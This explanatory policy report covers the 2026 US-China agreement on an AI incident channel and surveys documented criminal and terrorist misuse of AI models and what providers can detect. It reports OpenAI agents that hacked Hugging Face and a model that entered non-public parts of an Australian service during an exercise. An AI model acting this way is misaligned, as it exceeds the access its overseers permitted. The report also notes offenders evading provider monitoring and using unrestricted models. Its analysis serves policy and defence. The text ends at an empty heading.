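# Sharing information on criminal and terrorist misuse of AI between the United States and China

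## What have Washington and Beijing agreed to tell each other about AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold government-to-government talks on artificial intelligence, the AI Dialogue, and to set up a line of communication for AI incidents, the AI incident channel. The two countries build the world's most powerful AI models and compete hard over them. Each government also has reason to fear that the other will use AI to spy and to attack, so officials on both sides have grounds for keeping quiet when one of their own systems fails. They may have less reason to keep quiet about crimes by private people, since a gang that robs banks with the help of an AI model is a problem for both governments. American and Chinese police have exchanged information on drug traffickers, hackers and fraudsters before, with mixed results. Criminal and terrorist misuse might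 therefore be the easiest kind of AI incident for the two governments to tell each other about. The published terms of the September agreement neither require this nor rule it out.

### Models and incidents

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, give Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as examples, and put China slightly behind. Customers often reach frontier models through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released its best-known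 models this way. A frontier model can also be open-weight.

An *AI incident* is an event in which the use, failure or behaviour of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The term covers events that a government would feel very differently about reporting. *Non-state misuse* is harmful use of a model by people or groups not acting for a government, such as a ransomware gang that has a model search a bank's network for a way in. A malfunction can cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, some 700 of the American company OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Lim and Kok describe the agents as autonomous. In a state operation, a government is the user. Anthropic accused Beijing in November 2025 of using its model Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign. Axios' *Trump's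 China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) recalled the case on the eve of the May summit and added that both countries were testing what frontier models could do in offensive cyber operations.

A *misuse report* is a message from one government to the other describing a case of non-state misuse. For example, American officials might tell their Chinese counterparts how a fraud ring had used a particular model. Such a report includes a judgment about who was behind the act, which can be difficult to make because a break-in by a gang can look much the same to the victim as one by an intelligence service.

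### Geneva, Busan and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them in November 2023. The White House wrote afterward that its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, and China was the only culprit it named. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account instead complained of American restrictions on China's AI sector and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. No second round followed, but Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

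President Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and mostly discussed trade. According to the Chinese account, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with combating telecom fraud, money laundering and illegal immigration. The White House's summary of the results covered tariffs, fentanyl and rare earths.

The subject became urgent in the spring of 2026 because AI models had suddenly become much better at finding flaws in software. Just before Trump travelled to Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. It argued that Chinese models would probably catch up soon, and that a malicious user could do catastrophic harm anywhere with a model built in either country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already warned that attackers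 might use AI against American banks on a large scale.

Non-state actors first appeared in the diplomatic record on 14 May 2026, during the Beijing summit. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. The phrase comes from the Reuters report's paraphrase of a CNBC interview with Treasury Secretary Bessent, not from his quoted remarks. The plan reflected officials' fear that criminal or terrorist organisations would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system, which may help to explain why the Treasury Secretary was speaking for the United States on AI.

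Even at face value, this was a plan for prevention. A protocol of best practices would cover how a company guards a model, checks its customers or tests for dangerous abilities. Two governments could adopt one in full without ever telling each other about a case. Bessent also described little exchange between the two countries. Lawder reports that he said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and that it would put American best practices and values into the models and then take them to the world.

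Trump was vaguer when asked on the flight home what sort of guardrails he had discussed with Xi. He answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," as quoted in The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two sides had discussed AI. Lim and Kok write that the idea of an official dialogue came up in Beijing but that the governments did not formalise it then.

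### New York and the state visit

Relations over AI had worsened by the time negotiators met again. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, a practice known as distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the charge groundless.

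Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, nevertheless met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Afterwards Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The American idea had shifted since May, from keeping certain people away from models to telling the other side when something had gone wrong, whoever or whatever had caused it.

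The Chinese account covered this point in one sentence, which reported that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carried the text of the state news agency Xinhua. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) noted that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal and that no Chinese official had described it. Greer had kept chip export controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen, out of the talks. Stanciuc also cites an earlier report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Americans meant to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information. No other account of the September talks comes closer to the concern of May, but this one does not specify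 whose misuse the Americans had in mind.

Four days later Xi was at the White House. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes Trump as saying beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject of AI "exactly where it is", and Xi as speaking of keeping its development "always under human control". On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, said the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments published their lists of results soon afterwards, and both included the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still reported no major breakthroughs from the visit, though analysts saw value in the working groups.

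The American text is a White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Chinese text is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two texts match almost word for word, which suggests that negotiators agreed on the wording and then let each side adjust it.

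| | White House, in The Korea Times | Chinese list, in Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

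The White House said the leaders had also agreed to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence". The Chinese list does not include this point, and Chinese officials kept using "AI". Trump justified the change by saying that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", so the new name was probably not meant to narrow the agreement's scope. But an American official who took "SI incidents" literally might think the channel covered only the most advanced systems, and so exclude a scam run with an ordinary chatbot, which the Chinese text would cover.

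Neither text mentions criminals, terrorists or non-state actors, or defines an incident. The previous point in the Chinese list records joint work by the two countries' counter-narcotics and law enforcement agencies, but nothing connects it to the point on AI.

Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked on 28 September whether the new US-China talks would be enough of a framework for the world. He replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for settling AI policy and was also willing to keep up exchanges with the United States.

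### The November exchange

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. "Best practices" was also the phrase used in May, but the reported November remarks do not mention its stated purpose at that time, which was to keep models from non-state actors.

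The Chinese state news agency Xinhua covered the same evening in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). The article reports the dialogue, the shared risks and the wish to prevent misunderstandings, but does not mention the channel.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, carried in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination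 to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Just before that, he had praised the results of cooperation against drugs and telecom and online fraud, but as in Busan, crime and AI were treated as separate subjects.

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the important result was the leaders' agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview. This agreement goes further than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, but it concerns governments' own use of AI. Bessent also cited cyberattacks carried out with "dangerous" Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead, without saying who the attackers were. The article does not mention warning Beijing or hearing from it.

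Whether the promised exchange took place depends on what counts as the exchange. The Korea Times, using a report by the South Korean agency Yonhap, took the November date to refer to the leaders' own meeting, and Bessent said in his speech that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. On that reading, the exchange happened and produced a principle on military decisions and some undefined guardrails. But Bessent had also said in September that officials would discuss protocols for communicating about AI safety incidents at their next meeting, in Shenzhen, and no public account shows that they did. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange two days before the summit. The Chinese account of the summit mentions neither the AI Dialogue nor the channel. Officials may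 have held a working session without publicizing it, but no one has established that they did. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a discussion for 23 November on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel, so specialists, at least, did not consider the matter closed.

### Staffing, threshold and reply

EconoTimes reported on 17 November that there were no public details on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The public accounts of Shenzhen do not include these details either.

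The talks so far suggest that economic officials may staff the channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The lead negotiators have been a Treasury Secretary and a vice-premier who handles the economy. They are sensible people to call about an attack on banks, but they do not run criminal investigations, and a misuse report would usually start with an investigator or a company's security team. If the channel stays with economic officials, someone will have to pass cases to them from the police. The two militaries are working on their own crisis-communication memorandum, which the Chinese list mentions separately from the AI channel.

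Each description of the arrangement has set a different threshold for incidents. In New York the Americans proposed notices about incidents that could affect national security. The September texts refer to incidents without any qualifier, and Bessent's November speech referred to "serious" ones. The wording matters more for crime than for most other subjects the channel might cover, because much crime that is serious to its victims is trivial to a national security official. A terrorist group's use of a model to prepare an attack on a power grid would qualify under any of these wordings, but a fraud ring's use of one to write messages to pensioners would probably qualify only under the September wording.

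Malfunctions raise the same difficulty. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patients' records. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether such an event, in a third country and with little known damage, would now call for a message to Beijing. EconoTimes also summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche argued that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack if the two lacked shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond.

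Past experience of getting replies is discouraging. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok call the record of direct lines since then patchy. The researchers they interviewed were cautiously hopeful. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought that a notification mechanism could work without strategic trust, since it only requires both sides to admit that they share vulnerabilities. Sun also thought that named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agreed that such a mechanism was easily achievable but doubted whether the two sides would use it well.

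EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) paraphrases Bessent's November speech as saying that the channel would let either government alert the other to a serious incident involving "its models". Read strictly, this has each government reporting on the models its own companies have built. That suits malfunctions, which the developer is likely to know about first, better than it suits crime. If a gang in Ohio used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Americans would hold all the evidence, and Beijing would have nothing to report until Washington told it. A channel on those terms would have no obvious place for reports from the victim's government, which usually learns of a crime first. Bessent may not have intended so strict a reading, and the September texts do not require it.

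## How do criminals and terrorists use AI models, and who sees them do it?

Most public knowledge of non-state misuse comes from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which ban offenders from their services and then publish accounts of some of the cases. Police forces add figures on victims and losses, but they can seldom tell which model an offender used. The public record is therefore fullest for crimes that people commit with American models over the internet. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents the company's most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Outsiders can't easily check such accounts, and Anthropic competes with several of the Chinese firms it accuses in the same report. Still, the cases are detailed enough to give a fair idea of what information one government might have for the other.

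### Fraud

There is more evidence about fraud than about any other misuse of AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts online crimes reported to the agency in 2025, included a section on AI for the first time in the series' 25 years. It recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Investment scams made up $632 million of those losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI put losses from all investment scams at $8.6 billion, so AI played a confirmed part in about 7 per cent of them by value.

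The true share may well be higher, and the bureau warned that its AI figures could be too low. A victim may recognise a fabricated video of a celebrity but cannot tell that a model wrote three months of affectionate messages. For the same reason, complaints rarely help identify which company's model the scammers used.

The companies' own cases fill part of that gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely worked from Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city known for scam compounds. American and Chinese police have both pursued compounds of this kind. The network's members ran several schemes at once. Some courted targets under false identities and then steered them into fake cryptocurrency or gold investments, while others posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages, and make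 images of forged passports and a fake trading platform. They also used it for office work, such as tracking workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI took this as a sign that some of the scammers might themselves be trafficking victims.

OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that they might have dealt with hundreds of targets. It doesn't know the total losses, and it could not confirm the scammers' claims that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars.

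A case in Anthropic's 2026 report reached far more people. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas that ran on Claude and had exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow customers on social media so that the apps would seem genuine. Customers had to buy coins to keep talking. Some told a persona about a serious illness or acute distress, and the persona stayed in character. Anthropic does not say how much customers spent.

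In both cases the model mainly supplied labour. Scammers have always been able to write love letters, but they needed someone who knew the target's language to type them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian network that had partly automated the work, combining manual prompting with an automated chatbot to lure young Indonesian men to a fake dating agency. Europol, the European Union's police agency, regards fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Its report *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026) says that fraud centres increasingly use voice chatbots to screen victims before a human scammer takes over. Europol expects AI agents that carry out parts of the crime by themselves to make the threat much worse.

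Many cases of misuse are known, but misuse is measured rather poorly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that criminal uses of AI-generated content were well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they were remained limited.

### Hacking and extortion

The best-known case of AI-assisted cybercrime dates from the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) put the ransom demands at between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency, and Anthropic wrote that some exceeded $500,000. Any payments may have been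 much smaller.

The criminal used Claude at almost every stage, including to look for targets, collect passwords and get into networks, and left some decisions to it, such as which data to take. Claude then analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand, and wrote the notes that appeared on their screens. Anthropic believed that such an attack would otherwise have required a team. It banned the accounts, built an automated tool to screen for similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

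The same announcement describes a person who sold several versions of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 each. Anthropic thought the seller could not have made the essential parts work without Claude. If so, this is a clearer example of AI enabling someone to commit a crime they otherwise couldn't than the extortion campaign, which may have been run by someone who was already a capable hacker.

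By 2026 the thefts were larger. Anthropic banned several groups it believed were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One theft, from a technology provider, took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, the thieves got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

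A Russian-speaking criminal attacked some thirty AI companies in about four days to try to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. The same person had previously attacked hotel booking platforms and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data.

This is strong evidence that criminals use models for serious hacking, but weaker evidence of how much difference the models make, because nobody knows what the same people would have stolen without them. Anthropic wrote that the attacks relied on familiar techniques and that AI had mainly cut the labour required. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results, and in several of the worst breaches a person directed every step.

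None of the hacking in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The criminals used cheaper, weaker models, so a literal reading of "SI incidents" could exclude all of these thefts.

### Terrorism

The public record on terrorists is much shorter. American prosecutors said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had used an AI chat program to look up explosives. However, a search engine might have helped him just as much. Anthropic sorts the cases in its 2026 report into seven areas of harm, from scams to conventional weapons, and terrorism is not one of them.

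The closest case to terrorism in that report is a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers, with separate copies of the model writing code, doing research and checking the results. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service.

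Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the cell. The Houthi movement, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controls most of northern Yemen. But it also runs a government there, so even if the engineers worked for the Houthis, officials could disagree about whether this was non-state misuse. They could also disagree about another case in the report, which Anthropic treated as misuse but Beijing might have called counterterrorism. Someone working in Chinese used Claude to recruit informants with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Beijing designates those units as terrorists, and Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

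Experts have described many more uses than anyone has documented. Chan wrote *AI risks from non-state actors* for a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. He suggested that terrorists could use models to gather information on targets, rehearse an attack against simulated defences or build cheap drones that find their own victims. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, agreed that the danger was real but thought that it came from combinations, such as a capable biological design tool and a poorly supervised laboratory.

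Few cases of terrorists using AI are public, partly because terrorist attacks are much rarer than scams and the services that investigate them tend to keep their evidence secret. The two governments may know of plots that never became public. Based on the public evidence, a channel that dealt only with terrorists' use of AI would have carried very little information so far.

### Biological and chemical weapons

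No public case shows a small group using a model to make a biological weapon, the misuse that most worries specialists. Anthropic published five cases of what it calls biological misuse, all by working scientists. Several were part of state-supported research. One scientist planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and another had Claude draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The last two cases involved work on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims, and are the closest in Anthropic's report to chemical weapons. Anthropic does not claim that anyone in the five cases intended harm, and it withheld the users' countries and institutions.

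These cases provide almost no evidence about criminals or terrorists. They are worrying because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus, and because the scientists had hidden who they were or what they were doing. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

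The best evidence on how a model could help an amateur comes from an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants used versions without safety classifiers, the programs that screen out dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what the companies would normally allow.

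The participants faced five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

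The smaller results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and a higher share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences when people asked for help with assembly.

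So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit on the main measure. It is still evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not get a beginner through the whole process. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who would know when a model was wrong, and about the models of late 2026.

Newer assessments are more worrying but less definite. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current ones, so it released Fable 5 with tighter restrictions on biology. Both statements concern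 risks that companies cannot rule out, and neither describes an attack, so for now a misuse report on biological weapons would probably describe a suspicious series of requests. Such a report would be hard to write because the evidence of intent might be no stronger than in Anthropic's five cases.

### What the provider of a model can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see a customer's account, payments and prompts, as long as it keeps the records. Automated classifiers pick out suspicious requests, and staff then look at the rest of the account and at other accounts that seem to belong to the same people. In May 2026 a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily. Investigators followed up on the request and found a platform that served dozens of life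 scientists, some with ties to military institutions. Companies also get leads from outside. OpenAI started looking for the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, where scammers were contacting their targets.

AI providers have a great advantage over police because they may see a crime being prepared. Police usually start with a victim, and by then the useful records may be gone. Europol complains that providers often no longer have the data when investigators ask for it, and that requests across borders are slow. Anthropic was able to watch the Yemeni cell write its guidance software, whereas outsiders have usually had to reconstruct such work from recovered weapons.

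The provider's view has large gaps, however. Providers seldom see what happens after a conversation ends, which is why OpenAI could not say how much the Cambodian network had stolen. Single conversations can also look harmless. The instructions behind the Chinese dating apps read like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed that customers were paying to talk to someone they believed was human. Some of the hackers used access stolen from legitimate customers, so their activity appeared under those customers' names.

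Offenders also divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that a growing number seemed to be doing this, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) added that criminal and covert activity rarely stays on a single platform. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. Each provider could see only part of the business, and Anthropic had to contact the others before anyone could see all of it.

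### Models that run somewhere else

Leading Chinese developers release most of their models as open-weight, while the strongest American models are available only as a service. A developer cannot see how a downloaded copy is used. But most people lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so they use the developer's website or app, or rent the model from a cloud company that hosts a copy. Who can see and report misuse therefore depends on where the model was running at the time.

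| Where the offender uses the model | Who could see the prompts | Government best placed to ask |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer's service, such as ChatGPT | The American developer | United States |
| A Chinese developer's service, such as DeepSeek's app | The Chinese developer | China |
| A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model | The cloud company, if it keeps records | The country where the company operates |
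| The offender's own machine | Nobody else, unless police seize the machine | Whichever country's police find it |

The third row means that Beijing can see less of how Chinese models are used than their origin suggests. Amazon and Microsoft have offered DeepSeek's models to their cloud customers since early 2025. If a fraudster rents one of those copies, an American company may hold the only records of its use.

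The misuse in the last row is the hardest for anyone to see. Europol reports that criminals trade models on the dark web that were built or altered to work without the usual restrictions, and that they improve these models with samples of malicious software and guides to fraud. Nobody can count how often criminals use such models, so the long list of cases involving Claude and ChatGPT doesn't prove that criminals prefer those two. The list may only reflect which companies are able to look for misuse and willing to publish what they find.

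### What each government could offer

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China, but resellers there provide access anyway, so American companies see a good deal of what people in China do with their models. Anthropic traced one hacking operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates at a university in the same province. They used Claude to scout foreign governments' networks, and Anthropic classed the operation as espionage. But when they broke into systems themselves, they concentrated on victims in China. Anthropic therefore had detailed records of break-ins at Chinese companies, which the Chinese police would presumably have wanted to see.

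Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. The material that reached Anthropic included internal code from a major state-owned company and an engineer's work on a case management system for a Chinese city's police. The practice gives Americans a partial view of how people use Chinese services, but Beijing would be embarrassed to receive any American report that drew on it.

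The US government does not automatically learn what AI companies know about misuse of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI write that they share findings with the authorities where appropriate, and they make many of those decisions themselves. An American official could pass on to China only what a company had chosen, or been obliged, to hand over.

The Chinese government may have more control over its providers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company that finds a user breaking the law to keep records and report it to the authorities. Chinese online services also generally tie accounts to a phone number registered in the user's real name. Beijing could therefore know a lot about how criminals in China misuse the models that Chinese companies host, and something about foreigners who use DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own apps. Chinese developers have published little that compares with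 the American threat reports, so outsiders can't tell how much misuse they detect.

Beijing has the least to offer when someone outside China downloads a Chinese model and uses it against Americans, though these cases might interest Washington most. American police would have access to the victims and perhaps the offender's computer, so the United States would have to give information to China rather than receive it. Even then, Beijing could do little about the criminal's copy of the model. It could ask the developer to build the next version differently. That would be useful, but the developer might see the request as an American attempt to restrict a competitor.

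If the two countries exchanged prompts, the United States could therefore give much more than it received. If they exchanged information about people, China could give more whenever the offenders were in China. In the case of the dating apps, for example, Anthropic had the conversations, Apple and Google had the app stores' records, and the customers were mostly Americans whom the FBI could interview, but only the Chinese police could go to the studio's office and question its owners. Anthropic wrote that it had shared its findings on the apps with Apple, Google and other AI laboratories, but did not mention the Chinese police.

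## Why might non-state misuse be easier to share than other AI incidents?

An AI incident is *shareable* if a government expects to gain more than it loses by telling its rival about it. The Chinese dating-app studio looks like an easy case. A report to the Chinese police would have revealed nothing about the American government, and it might have shut down a business that was deceiving Americans. Several experts in both countries think much non-state misuse is like this. They debated the idea most fully in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays Brookings published in January 2026. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued for cooperation, and three other members of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue replied.

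### The case for sharing

Information on non-state misuse may be easier to share because criminals and terrorists can attack either country. Chan wrote that both governments want to protect their infrastructure and public safety from such attacks, and Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant, thought the two governments saw the threat in much the same way. Rivals have cooperated against shared threats before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists cross-border crime among the risks that no country can manage alone, and gives the example of Chinese-American agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency.

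Government and company documents collected in April 2024 suggest less agreement than Zheng saw. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, compared 44 of these documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. It found strong agreement about the risk of unreliable systems but only moderate agreement about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A Chinese safety standard had mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the passage. A Chinese state-linked think tank did test models for advice on hazardous chemicals, but it treated such advice as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American documents focused more on how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities.

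Those documents predate Mythos, and Chinese leaders have since spoken about misuse more directly. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "prevent abuses and malicious use". The conference chair's statement called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports both statements.

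A government can also report a private criminal's misuse of AI without admitting any wrongdoing of its own. Zheng came closest to making this point. In military and economic affairs, each side worries about losing ground to the other. Cooperation against third parties is easier, in Zheng's view, because neither country has to limit its own AI development. Qi Haotian, the other Chinese essayist, wrote that preventing such harm was "not a concession to geopolitical rivals". Elmgren and Koh (2026), two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, apply the same idea in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They would use the channel for shared risks, including non-state misuse, and deal elsewhere with incidents that one side blames on a hostile government. But they do not single out misuse, since their list of shared risks also includes malfunctions,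 loss of control and theft.

A misuse report can leave out most of what a government or company wants to protect. Chan thought that even limited information about specific attempts would help agencies and companies recognise similar ones. Bucknall and colleagues, writing about joint research rather than case reports, identified four dangers in cooperating with a rival: it might advance harmful capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do damage. They judged that common protocols, including standards for reporting AI incidents, were less risky in these respects than joint testing or shared infrastructure, because protocols mostly codify what both sides already know. A report that a certain gang runs scams from a certain office would presumably be low-risk too, because it would contain almost nothing about how anyone builds a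 model.

Finally, Chan notes that American and Chinese police have exchanged information on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, "albeit to a limited degree". Officials would therefore have some experience to draw on. Elmgren and Koh point out that the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents, so they would have to work out from scratch how to communicate a warning about a runaway system.

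Chan also described what he called "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for the least restrictive AI system in either country. A scammer banned by one company can open an account with another. Chan used this to argue for common safety guidelines, but it is also a good reason to share cases, because a ban achieves little if the next company does not know about the offender. Restrictions do seem to differ. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (May 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models.

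### Doubts about the case

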